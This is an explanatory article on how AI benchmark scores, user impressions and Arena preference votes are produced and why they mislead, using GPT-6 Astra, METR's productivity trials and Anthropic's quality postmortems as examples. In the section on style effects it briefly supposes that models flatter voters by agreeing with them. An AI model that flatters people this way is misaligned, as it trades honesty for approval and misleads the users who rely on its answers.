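# Choosing benchmarks for a new reasoning model, and why impressions of it mislead

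## What a benchmark score is made of

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, and a rule for scoring the answers, which people use to compare AI models. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a new language model, and outside groups run their own tests. The resulting percentages are the closest thing the field has to a common measure of ability, and small differences between them matter a lot. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes the leading models as "nearly indistinguishable" and adds that independent testing does not always confirm what developers report.

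Benchmarks gained this role partly because of a funding problem. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka's *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), the US defence research agency DARPA had funded a generation of grand promises about machine intelligence but had no good way to judge progress on them. In the late 1980s it turned to narrow problems, with public data for building systems and unseen data for scoring them. In an early speech recognition test, in March 1987, systems transcribed 100 recorded sentences. Pallett's *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* barred teams from tuning their systems on the test sentences, but it allowed many exceptions, which Pallett acknowledged would limit the future use of the material. The method gained prominence in 2012 with ImageNet, a contest in naming the object in a photograph. A neural network from the University of Toronto got 16.4%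 of the images wrong, against 26.2% for the runner-up, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), and a year later the vast majority of entrants were using networks of the same type. Tests for language models followed, including MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions. New tests now appear and are beaten "with clockwork regularity", according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

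### From prompt to percentage

GPQA Diamond is a convenient example because it is simple. It consists of 198 graduate-level science questions, each with four possible answers. It is now saturated, meaning that the best models score too near the top for it to separate them, but harder tests work the same way. Epoch AI, a research group that runs many such tests, describes the stages of producing a score in *Why benchmarking is hard*.

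The evaluator first writes a prompt containing the instructions, the question and the four options. In one popular software library, the prompt instructs the model to think step by step and end with a line giving the letter of its answer. In another, the prompt requests the letter without instructing the model to think. The evaluator also chooses a sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of each next word is. The defaults in common libraries range from 0 to 1.

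The prompt then goes to whichever company hosts the model. Epoch AI found that faults at the host are the largest source of evaluation errors, and that they affect new models most. Some hosts returned empty answers. Others cut answers off at a lower length than they advertised, so a model could get no credit for a question it was about to answer correctly.

The grader, which can be a program, a person or a second model, then decides whether each answer counts. For GPQA Diamond it is usually a few lines of code that search the response for a letter and compare it with the key. A match earns 1 and anything else earns 0. If the search is strict, the score can depend more on formatting than on what the evaluator set out to measure. In Epoch AI's runs, Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, because it often failed to put its answer in the required form.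 Running it 16 times made the figure more precise but did not make it a better measure of scientific knowledge.

The score is the average of those ones and zeros. People usually want to use it to estimate how the model would do on all questions of that sort, most of which nobody has written. Freiesleben and Zezulka give sufficient conditions for doing so: the items played no part in building the model, they were drawn independently from the wider pool of questions, and there are enough of them. Most benchmarks don't really meet the sampling condition, because their writers include the questions they can think of and check rather than sampling from a whole field such as graduate science.

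The same model can get different scores depending on how it is evaluated. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured 55% over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributed the gap to evaluation settings but could not say which ones, because people who publish scores often leave out the prompt and temperature.

On longer tasks, the score also depends on the scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. A language model alone can only produce text, so to repair a fault in a large program it needs a scaffold to open files, run code and return the results. The benchmark therefore tests the scaffold as much as the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists GPT-6 Astra at its highest setting as scoring 62.7% with one scaffold and 98.6% with another.

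### Reasoning models and reasoning effort

Most models that now compete for the top scores are reasoning models, meaning developers have trained them to work through a problem at length before answering. Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, defines them as models that output an intermediate step-by-step trace, followed by the answer. He warns against taking "reasoning" to mean that the model thinks as a person does.

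The training recipe for R1, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, shows where the trace comes from. The model attempts problems that a program can check, such as mathematics with a known result or code that has to pass tests. A correct final answer earns a reward of 1 and an incorrect one 0, with a further reward for keeping to the required format. The reward does not depend on the reasoning in the trace, yet training on it was enough for the model to start writing out intermediate steps, backtracking and correcting its own mistakes. This reward is almost the same as the grader in a benchmark with checkable answers. Reasoning models may well do better on tests of that form than on work that no program can mark, which matters when most of the available scores come from such tests.

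The model does its working in the trace, so the trace's length limits how much it can do. A longer trace leaves room to try a second approach or check a result. A model that runs out of room before it reaches an answer gets nothing for the item. Epoch AI notes that the open model gpt-oss 120B needs more than 32,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) for a proper run of GPQA Diamond. Developers therefore offer the same model with several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much it thinks before answering. *GPT-6 Astra*, a page from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, lists that model's scores on the company's Intelligence Index, which combines results on many benchmarks into a single number. The model scores 43 at low effort, 52 at medium, which is the default, and 57 at maximum. Someone who reads the headline figure and then tries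 the model at the default setting is using a weaker configuration than the one that produced the figure.

### Kinds of test

The main difference between benchmarks lies in how the grader reaches its verdict, because that decides which abilities the test can cover at all.

Multiple-choice tests are the easiest to mark, since a program can do it and the results are almost beyond dispute. But a model can get some answers right by guessing, and picking an answer from four is a different task from producing one. Exact-answer tests, common in mathematics, remove the options and compare the model's final result with a stored one, so guessing rarely works. However, every item must have a single answer that a program can recognise, which rules out most questions about judgement.

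With code, the grader can run the answer instead of reading it. SWE-bench Verified uses 500 real problems from software projects. The grader runs a suite of tests on the model's change, so any solution that passes counts, including one nobody anticipated. It is also an agent test, since the model normally acts through a scaffold over many steps. Other agent tests have the model operate a computer or deal with a customer. In tau-bench, a second language model plays the customer, and the choice of that model can noticeably shift the tested model's score. Agent tests are fragile because each item needs a working environment. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench problems for two of its models because of infrastructure trouble.

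A market analysis or a legal memo has no answer key. Graders can mark such work against a rubric, a list of requirements that a good piece should meet, but someone must then decide how to turn the marks into a score. The 1987 speech test had two scores, the share of words recognised and the share of sentences without a single error. In one part of that test the sentences averaged 8.36 words, so a system that got 95% of its words right would have got only about 65% of its sentences entirely right, if its errors fell independently. Similarly, a model that meets most of the rubric's requirements on every task can score well when points are added up and poorly when it must meet every requirement to pass a task.

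Head-to-head votes don't require a standard of correctness. People compare two models' outputs and pick the one they prefer, and the Elo rating formula, borrowed from chess, turns the votes into a ranking. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports ratings of 1318 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 1271 for Claude Fable 5.2 in a test of interactive 3D scenes judged by human graders. On the usual Elo scale, a 47-point lead corresponds to winning about 57% of comparisons. The ratings are relative to the other models in the pool, and both scenes in a comparison might be bad.

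For years, the preferred benchmarks were text-only, easy to grade and quick to attempt, and human experts still outperformed models on them. In *RIP classic benchmarks*, Epoch AI calls this combination obsolete and expects useful new benchmarks to drop at least one of these features, which makes them slower and more expensive to build.

### Chance

Even if the evaluator fixes the prompt, the host, the grader, the scaffold and the effort, a second run will usually give a slightly different score, because the model's answers are partly random. A different set of 198 equally good questions would also have given a different score. *evalci* (2026), a paper presenting software for comparing evaluations, points out that one model's scores can differ between two runs by more than the published gap between two models.

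The standard error is the typical size of this chance error. For a test on which each item earns 1 or 0, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it as

standard error = √( s(1 − s) / n )

where s is the share of items correct and n is the number of items. Take a model that scores 80% on 100 items. Then s(1 − s) is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16; dividing by 100 gives 0.0016, and the square root of that is 0.04, or 4 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, so the result is compatible with a true ability anywhere from about 72% to 88%. A rival with 84% on the same test could easily be no better.

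The error shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many items, and 400 would bring it down to 2 points. At 80% correct, the error is about a third of a point on MMLU's 14,042 questions and nearly 3 points on GPQA Diamond's 198. Consistent with this, Epoch AI found no statistically significant differences when it ran gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond under various prompts and temperatures, even though the averages ranged from 74% to 80%.

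Repeating the test reduces only part of this uncertainty. It averages out the randomness in the model's answers, but not the luck of which questions ended up in the benchmark, so running 100 items 16 times is not equivalent to running 1,600 items. The formula also assumes that the items are independent, and it accounts only for chance. A wrong answer key or a truncated response pushes the score in the same direction every time, and error bars don't include that kind of error.

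### Three questions behind one number

People use benchmark scores to judge which model is best, how much better a new model is than the last one, and whether a model can do a given job. These are different questions, and people often switch between them without noticing.

Finding the best model requires only a ranking, and for a long time benchmark rankings were reliable. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt reports that rankings of image classifiers carried over from ImageNet to other datasets, including one built to be as unlike it as possible, although the accuracy figures did not. He does not extend this finding to language models. Their benchmarks combine many tasks, and adding weak models to the comparison can change the order at the top. Which model is best also depends on the subject. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks,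 but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on Epoch AI's overall index and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164, but on the software part Astra scores 164 and Fable 167. A test for choosing the best model should cover the subject the evaluator cares about, use the same items and conditions for every model, and be hard enough for the leading models' answers to differ on some items.

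The size of an improvement is harder to establish, because the distances between scores must be meaningful. Artificial Analysis reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5 points higher than its predecessor. The predecessor's score varies by 14 points with reasoning effort, so the gain can be interpreted only if the settings for both models are stated. The share of errors that each point removes also depends on the starting score. Going from 50% to 55% removes a tenth of a model's errors, while going from 90% to 95% removes half of them. Measuring progress requires running the old and new models on identical items under matched conditions, with plenty of room above the old model's score.

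Whether a model can do a given job depends on whether its work meets an acceptable standard, regardless of how other models perform, and every model tested may fall short. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard the group sets for its employees, including the two at the top of its capability index. A ranking could not have shown this, because some model always comes first. Testing whether a model can do a job requires the job itself or something very close to it, and a different set-up. Epoch AI considers one standard scaffold usually sufficient for comparing models, but for finding out how much a model can do, it recommends the leading commercial products, even though results from such tailored software are hard to compare across models.

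## What a few days of use can and cannot show

Most people form an opinion of a new model within a week, before they see any careful test of it. They read the announcement, watch some demonstrations and try the model on their own work, and each of these steps can introduce error. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is a convenient example because so many people wrote down their first impressions of it.

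### How an impression forms

A model's announcement sets users' expectations before they try it. OpenAI introduced Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". At the press briefing, the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI (artificial general intelligence) and signed off with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Most paying customers could not use the model yet. By the time they could, they already had expectations, and people easily interpret ambiguous results to fit what they expect.

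OpenAI's launch page included demonstration clips of Astra operating software, with a footnote saying they were edited excerpts. Viewers can't tell how many attempts came before the one on screen. Clips from users have the same problem, since people tend to post what worked. In *Recreating Minecraft is Not a Benchmark*, Mehta (2026) writes that within an hour of the launch his feed had filled with the same five demonstrations, including Minecraft recreated from a single prompt, a ball bouncing in a rotating box and a pelican riding a bicycle.

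These stunts have a shared prompt but no rule for scoring the result, so they are incomplete as benchmarks. A ten-second clip of a Minecraft clone can look right without showing whether the game saves the player's world. Developers also know which stunts are popular. The programmer Simon Willison has long asked new models for the pelican, and Willison (2026), in *Introducing GPT-6 Astra for developers*, spotted one in OpenAI's promotional video. Testers can no longer assume that the developer has never seen the prompt, though the video doesn't show that OpenAI trained Astra to draw pelicans.

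When users try the new model, many of their prompts are too easy to reveal a difference in ability between it and the old one. If both models handle 38 of a user's 40 requests well, the user can compare their ability only on the other 2. On the 38, the user is comparing tone, speed and formatting.

Users also miss failures. A language model's wrong answers are usually as fluent as its right ones, so someone who doesn't already know the answer can't easily tell them apart. Artificial Analysis reports a hallucination rate, which is how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know, as a share of the questions it fails to answer correctly. Astra's rate at maximum effort was still 51%, though that is down from 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

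Even someone who picks hard prompts and checks every answer will usually have too few prompts to compare two models reliably. Suppose the new model and an older one are equally good, so that each is equally likely to win any given prompt, and there are no ties. Ten prompts then have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely outcomes. The new model wins exactly seven prompts in 120 of these, eight in 45, nine in 10 and all ten in 1, so it wins at least seven in 176 of the 1,024, or about 17% of the time. The chance that either model wins at least seven is double that, about 34%.

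A real difference is about as easy to miss. A model that would win 60% of prompts in the long run loses a ten-prompt comparison about 17% of the time and ties about 20% of the time.

When a model is popular, many people run small comparisons at once. If ten people each try ten prompts on two equal models, the chance that at least one of them sees the new model win seven or more is about 85%, and that person has the most interesting result to post. AInauten's *ChatGPT 6 Astra Defeats Fable 5.1 in 10 of 15 Test Scenarios* summarises a launch-week comparison by the reviewer Nate Herk that took 100 hours. If the two models were equal, each would have about a 15% chance of winning at least 10 of the 15 scenarios. Spending 100 hours may have made each verdict more careful, but it didn't make the sample larger than 15.

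### What early testers got right about Astra

Some reviewers had access to Astra before the launch. Berman (2026) called it "the best model I've ever used. Period." and posted demonstrations, including a clone of the game SimCity. Berman disclosed that Astra had worked on the clone for five days straight and had not finished when the clip went out. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, ran more than 20 billion tokens through the model, far more than most people ever will, and concluded that it could do the work of an AI engineer, from labelling data to launching and monitoring training runs. But the newsletter was running similar work on rival models, and said it wrote about Astra because OpenAI had been the most generous with trial limits. The write-up therefore showed a lot about what Astra could do but little about whether it was better than the alternatives.

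Parrott's *Astra is worth the fuss. We're still keeping Fable* was the most useful of these reviews and the least sweeping. Parrott reported that staff at the media company Every liked Astra for writing, consulting work and visual prototypes, but that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 still did better on complicated apps. Astra also tended to add things the task didn't need, such as a guided-breathing exercise when one colleague asked for a cosy island.

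Independent scores were less favorable than the general mood. Artificial Analysis gave Astra 61 on the version of its Intelligence Index in use that week, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and 5 points below Fable 5.1. OpenAI's launch page listed almost the same figures, well below the claim about the world's most intelligent model. Compared with its predecessor, Astra gained about 80 Elo points on one test of long office assignments but lost about 80 on another test of professional tasks.

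The testers were probably right that Astra had made a leap in the things they tried. They were most enthusiastic about 3D scenes and computer use, and several commentators pointed out at the time that the mainstream leaderboards barely cover either. Epoch AI's index, which uses a different mix of benchmarks, put Astra above every earlier model. But the testers' impressions don't show that it was the best model, because that also depends on all the things they didn't try.

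### Can users tell whether AI is helping them?

None of this shows how wrong an impression can be when an expert works on familiar material for longer than an afternoon. The best evidence on that comes from a randomised trial run in early 2025 by METR, a non-profit that studies what AI systems can do. The models it used are long obsolete, so it no longer shows how useful AI is, but it still lets us compare what people believed with what happened.

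*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each programmer listed real tasks that needed doing and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed for each task. When it was, the programmers could use any AI tool or none; most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens, logged their times and earned $150 an hour. They completed 246 tasks, 136 of them with AI allowed, at about two hours each. Each person therefore worked roughly 30 hours, comparable to a working week with a new model.

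The researchers defined the effect of AI as

change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1

and adjusted it for difficulty, since the tasks that the coin flip assigned to AI happened to be slightly harder. The programmers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. After the study they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, they expected 76 minutes, remembered 80 and took 119. Outside experts did worse: 34 economists and 54 machine learning specialists predicted savings of 39% and 38%.

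The programmers could generally tell which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts of individual task times had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, but they misjudged what the AI contributed. The screen recordings suggest how that could happen. With AI allowed, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting, reviewing output and sitting idle. Some said that working with AI took less effort. Becker and colleagues found the evidence on effort unclear, but if the work did feel easier, it would be natural to remember it as taking less time.

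Not all of this applies to judging a new model. The trial compared AI with no AI, not one model with another. It also used projects where AI had the least to add, because the programmers already knew them so well. But the programmers were wrong about the direction of the difference AI made, and the difference between a model and its successor is probably smaller than the difference between having an assistant and not having one.

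The measured effect changed quickly between the first trial and the follow-up, and it has become hard to measure. METR (2026) began the second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first, and more than 800 tasks. AI reduced completion time by 18% for the returning developers, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the new recruits, the reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

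METR considers even these figures unreliable, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing by hand, which are likely the tasks where AI helps most. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Others ran several agents at once and couldn't say how long any single task had taken. The lower pay of $50 an hour probably made recruitment worse. METR thinks the true speed-up was likely larger than its estimates, but calls the data very weak evidence on how much larger. It is working on a new design and is considering options including shorter and better-paid experiments, fixed tasks, and assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI.

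Some of this selection was present from the start. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant in the first trial describes holding back important or daunting tasks and warns that citing the result three months later would be a mistake.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. At the time, it knew of only its own first trial as a study that had collected both self-reported and measured effects of AI for the same people on the same measure. Survey respondents reported a median threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work. Part of that gap may be real, because AI makes it easy to do things that hardly matter, such as building an unnecessary interactive dashboard. METR's own staff, who know the earlier result, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR also examined seven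 people who had claimed at least tenfold gains on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change.

Larger datasets suggest the same thing, though less clearly. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes a 2025 survey by DORA, a research programme on software delivery, in which most developers felt that AI had helped them. Activity logs from the analytics company Faros AI showed a steep rise in the time spent reviewing code. By May 2026, in logs covering 22,000 developers, the individual gains had persisted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster. The person using the model may never see these problems, because a reviewer or whoever is on call has to deal with them. The logs can't establish that AI caused them. *Vibe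 Coding* also needs careful reading, because it describes METR's follow-up estimate for the returning developers as "essentially unchanged", when it had gone from 19% more time to 18% less.

### When users noticed what the tests had missed

Users' reports can still reveal real problems. In August 2025 people began complaining that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* confirmed the decline and described three faults behind it. One sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. Another corrupted the choice of words, so that Thai or Chinese characters could appear in an English answer. A third, in the software that prepares the model for Google's chips, sometimes made the system drop the most probable next word. Anthropic denied ever lowering quality because of demand or server load.

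The company's evaluations had not detected any of this. The company attributed the miss to noisy evaluations, Claude's tendency to recover from isolated mistakes, and privacy rules that limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The routing fault was also rare at first, affecting about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. Even if every one of those answers had been wrong, the score on a benchmark of single questions would have dropped by less than a point, too little to notice on a 198-item test with a standard error of nearly 3 points.

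But the fault affected some users more than others. Once a conversation had reached the wrong kind of server, its later messages were likely to go there too, so some people got bad answers repeatedly while others saw nothing wrong. This is why users' complaints contradicted one another. In the worst hour, after an unrelated change on 29 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted over the period.

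Something similar happened in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced another wave of complaints to three changes in the product around the model:

- On 4 March the company lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. Its own tests had shown only a slight loss of intelligence. Users said the tool felt less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.
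- On 26 March it released an update that should have cleared old reasoning once from sessions left idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive. The bug got past code reviews, automated tests and the company's own use of the product.
- On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short. Weeks of testing had shown no harm, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one of them, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

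The API, which outside evaluators usually use to test a model, was unaffected. Someone who reran a standard benchmark through it that month would have correctly found nothing wrong with the model, even though users were right that something was wrong with the product.

In both episodes, people were judging a change in a tool they used every day for familiar work, and many could point to a particular symptom. That is easier than ranking a new model against its rivals after a weekend of use. Even so, Anthropic said both times that it had trouble at first distinguishing these reports from normal variation in feedback. Its two accounts cover only complaints that turned out to have a cause, so they don't show how many waves of complaints had none. After the first episode, the company promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems. After the second, it promised to test every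 change to Claude Code's instructions more broadly and to release riskier changes gradually.

### Making informal use informative

A person with a few days and no budget can avoid most of these errors by borrowing from METR's trial, in which participants listed their tasks in advance, were randomly assigned a method for each one, and recorded how long it took.

The user should choose the prompts before the new model exists, or at least before trying it. Otherwise, the user may be tempted to keep the ones that gave striking results. Recent work is a good source, particularly jobs on which the current model failed or needed a lot of correction, because a better model has room to improve on them. The user notes what an acceptable answer to each prompt must contain, then gives both models the same prompts in fresh sessions, with the same files and tools, and records the reasoning effort. *The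 Pelican comparison grid for Astra is pretty interesting* (Willison, 2026) shows how a little structure makes even a joke prompt more informative. Willison gave the same request to Astra and three GPT-5.6 models at each available effort level and recorded the cost of every drawing. Astra's low-effort drawing cost under 10 cents and beat every GPT-5.6 drawing, though below maximum effort Astra still couldn't reliably put the pelican's legs on both sides of the bicycle. This finding covers only one kind of drawing, and Willison could see which model had made each one.

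Hiding the models' names deals with that last problem. A friend or a short script can remove the names and shuffle the answers, and the user judges each one before seeing which model wrote it. Visitors to the website MC-Bench vote between two Minecraft builds without knowing which AI made them, according to The Coding Love's *This site pits AIs against each other to build Minecraft models*, though such votes have other problems. Someone who knows the models' habits may still recognize their work. Astra often puts a red neckerchief on its pelicans, and Berman noticed that its designs kept its predecessor's forest green.

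The verdict should also rest on checking the answers, by running code, redoing calculations and looking up citations. If checking every answer would take too long, it is better to check a few from each model at random than to pick those that look suspicious, which would miss fluent errors. The log should include every prompt and its outcome, even if the user gave up on it. If speed matters, it should also include start and finish times, because the developers in METR's study remembered theirs so badly.

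If a user tries two models on 30 prompts, both might pass or both might fail on 22 of them, leaving only 8 that separate the models. If the new model wins 6 of those 8, the user has a reason to keep testing but not much more, because it would do at least that well about 14% of the time even if the models were equally good. It would win all 8 by chance only 1 time in 256, so luck would be an unlikely explanation for that result. Small private tests can therefore find large differences on the user's own work, but finding smaller ones takes far more prompts.

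The log is worth keeping after the decision, because if the model seems to get worse a few months later, the user can rerun the same prompts in the same product and compare the answers. Anthropic said that the specific, reproducible examples people sent in made it possible to find and fix the faults of spring 2026.

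## What preference votes measure

A user who hides the models' names and logs every verdict is running a fair but small test. Arena, a public website that opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena, runs much the same test on a huge scale. In June 2026 it reported more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes.

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes the procedure. A visitor types a prompt and gets answers from two models, labelled only A and B. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting that A is better, B is better, they tie or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. It also chooses the two models, so a visitor can't request a favourite.

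### From votes to ratings

Ranking models by their share of wins would be unfair, because some face stronger opponents than others. Arena instead fits a Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that is also common in sports rankings. It gives each model i a positive strength π_i and assumes that

P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j)

A computer then finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most likely. Suppose A beats B in two votes out of three, and B beats C in two out of three. Strengths of 4, 2 and 1 fit these results, and the formula predicts that A would beat C in four votes out of five, even if voters have never compared the two.

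The leaderboard converts strengths to the Elo scale, on which a 400-point lead means ten times the strength. For ratings R_i and R_j, the formula becomes

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_j − R_i)/400))

IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on the text board for the week of 16 to 22 November 2026, with 1527 points, and Claude Fable 5.2 seventh, with 1503. Putting the 24-point gap into the formula gives 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.06)), so voters would prefer Carbon's answer about 53% of the time, leaving ties aside. The ratings had 95% intervals of ±10 and ±9. If their errors are independent, Carbon's true win rate is between about 51% and 55%, so voters probably do prefer it, but only slightly.

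### What pooling repairs and what it leaves

Carbon's rating rested on 4,262 votes. The older Claude Opus 4.6 had 84,188, which narrowed its interval to ±3. No individual could collect that many comparisons. Hiding the models' names also stops voters from rewarding a model for its reputation. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that introduced the system, reported that the crowd's votes agreed well with those of expert raters.

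Pooling votes cancels out only the errors that differ from voter to voter. If most voters share a taste or miss the same mistakes, extra votes make the rating more precise but don't remove that bias.

Many of the prompts are also easy. Only 5.5% are expert-level, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. Arena has a separate board for these prompts, which it says distinguish models more sharply. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 197,217 prompts that the site had sent to one developer and found that about 20% were duplicates or near-duplicates. The paper also mentions an older set of 33,000 Arena conversations with dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer.

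Voters also miss factual errors. In July 2026 Arena used AI search agents to check more than 2 million claims from real conversations. On the text board, 87% of the claims were true, and answers averaged five claims each. If errors were independent, about half of all five-claim answers would contain at least one false claim, but the real share is probably lower because errors tend to cluster. The models that voters preferred were only slightly more factual than the others. Arena now offers an optional ranking that gives factuality a 25% weight, but its default ranking leaves factuality out.

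Asking people to judge accuracy separately may not make their evaluations more reliable. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors above those that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Scoring accuracy separately made AI judges better at catching errors but did not significantly improve crowd workers' evaluations.

### How far style moves the ranking

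In 2024 users wondered why the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked so high on the arena and Claude so low, when their own experience suggested otherwise. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the research group that then ran the site, tested whether presentation was the reason. The group added four features to the Bradley-Terry model: the difference between the two answers in length, and in the number of headers, lists and bold phrases. For length, the feature was based on

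(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

so the difference between 20 and 40 tokens counts for much more than the difference between 500 and 520. The fit then estimates how much each feature affects the vote, and the models' ratings reflect what remains.

Length had by far the largest effect of the four factors, with a coefficient of 0.249. Lists came second, at 0.031. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

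The adjustment can also remove too much. A model that explains its reasoning step by step writes longer answers, and the explanation may also make them better. LMSYS acknowledged that it couldn't separate these effects with its data and said it hoped to run randomised trials. Arena later added an adjustment for sentiment, with the same caveat. This may correct for some flattery, but a model can also flatter users by agreeing with them in neutral language.

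### Llama 4 and private testing

If voters have predictable tastes, a developer can build a model to suit them. In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick jumped to second place on the arena. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that users were confused because they found it no better than models ranked below it. The model on the arena was a different version from the one people could download, "optimized for conversationality". The site said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to suit human preferences (Willison, 2025). It released more than 2,000 of the votes with the answers, added the public version of Maverick and tightened its rules. The original votes didn't apply to the public version, though they may well have been accurate for the one voters saw.

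Later that month Singh and colleagues reported that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the main arena before the Llama 4 release, plus 16 on the board for images. Developers didn't have to publish the scores of variants they dropped. Even if the variants are equally good, the highest of their ratings is usually too high, because every rating contains some chance error. If 27 identical models each have a standard error of 10 points, the top score will exceed their true rating by about 20 points on average. Only 26 points separated first place from tenth on the text board in November 2026.

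The researchers tried a small version of this on the live site. They entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

Arena replied that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the gap between their scores was ordinary noise. That is true, but noise alone lets a developer gain by publishing only the best score.

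How much developers gain is harder to settle. The paper reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants in one passage, and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. Arena objected that the size of the gain depended on an arbitrary assumption about how widely the variants' scores would spread. It estimated the boost at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, falling to zero as people vote on the released model. This estimate is reasonable for the part of the gain that comes from luck. But variants can also differ in how much voters like them, and the advantage from choosing a better-liked variant doesn't fade with more votes. Arena approves of such choices because they help developers find their best model. Singh and colleagues worry that developers are fitting their models to the habits of one website's voters.

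The disagreement is therefore about whether a model that improves on the arena also improves elsewhere. Singh and colleagues tested this by training three copies of a small model, with arena conversations making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples. On 500 difficult arena prompts, the copies' win rates against a version of Llama were 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9%, respectively. Their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. Training on arena conversations made the model much better at arena prompts but no more knowledgeable. Arena noted that an AI judge, not human voters, had decided the wins, so the experiment can't show how far the model would have climbed on the real leaderboard.

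Large developers also had more of this material to learn from. The paper estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all arena data, while 83 open-weight models together had received less than a third. Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Several of the researchers behind the paper worked at Cohere, which enters its own models, and Arena has since become a company that it says investors valued at $3.1 billion in October 2026.

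The researchers wanted Arena to publish every variant's score and to limit how many variants a developer could test at once, suggesting a limit of three. In its reply, Arena promised neither, but said it would state explicitly that every developer may test several variants. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* records other fixes. Since September 2025, Arena has tagged models it tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until they receive enough new votes. Arena also discards votes from people with abnormal voting patterns, most copies of very common prompts, and conversations in which the user tried to make a model reveal its name.

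In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that the site had turned into blind comparisons. It found two new biases in these votes, and now corrects for both. Voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had just been using. Since July 2026 Arena has published automated scores for new models before enough people have voted, so an early score may not reflect human votes at all.

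### The boards in late 2026

Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led Epoch AI's capability index, which relies mostly on tests with checkable answers, in November 2026. But on Arena's text board that month, Gemini 4 models took the first three places and Meta's Muse Wonder came fourth, according to IT之家. No OpenAI model was in the top ten, even though GPT-6 Astra had joined the board in September. Fable 5.2 had the same rating as Claude Opus 4.6, which had been on the board since February.

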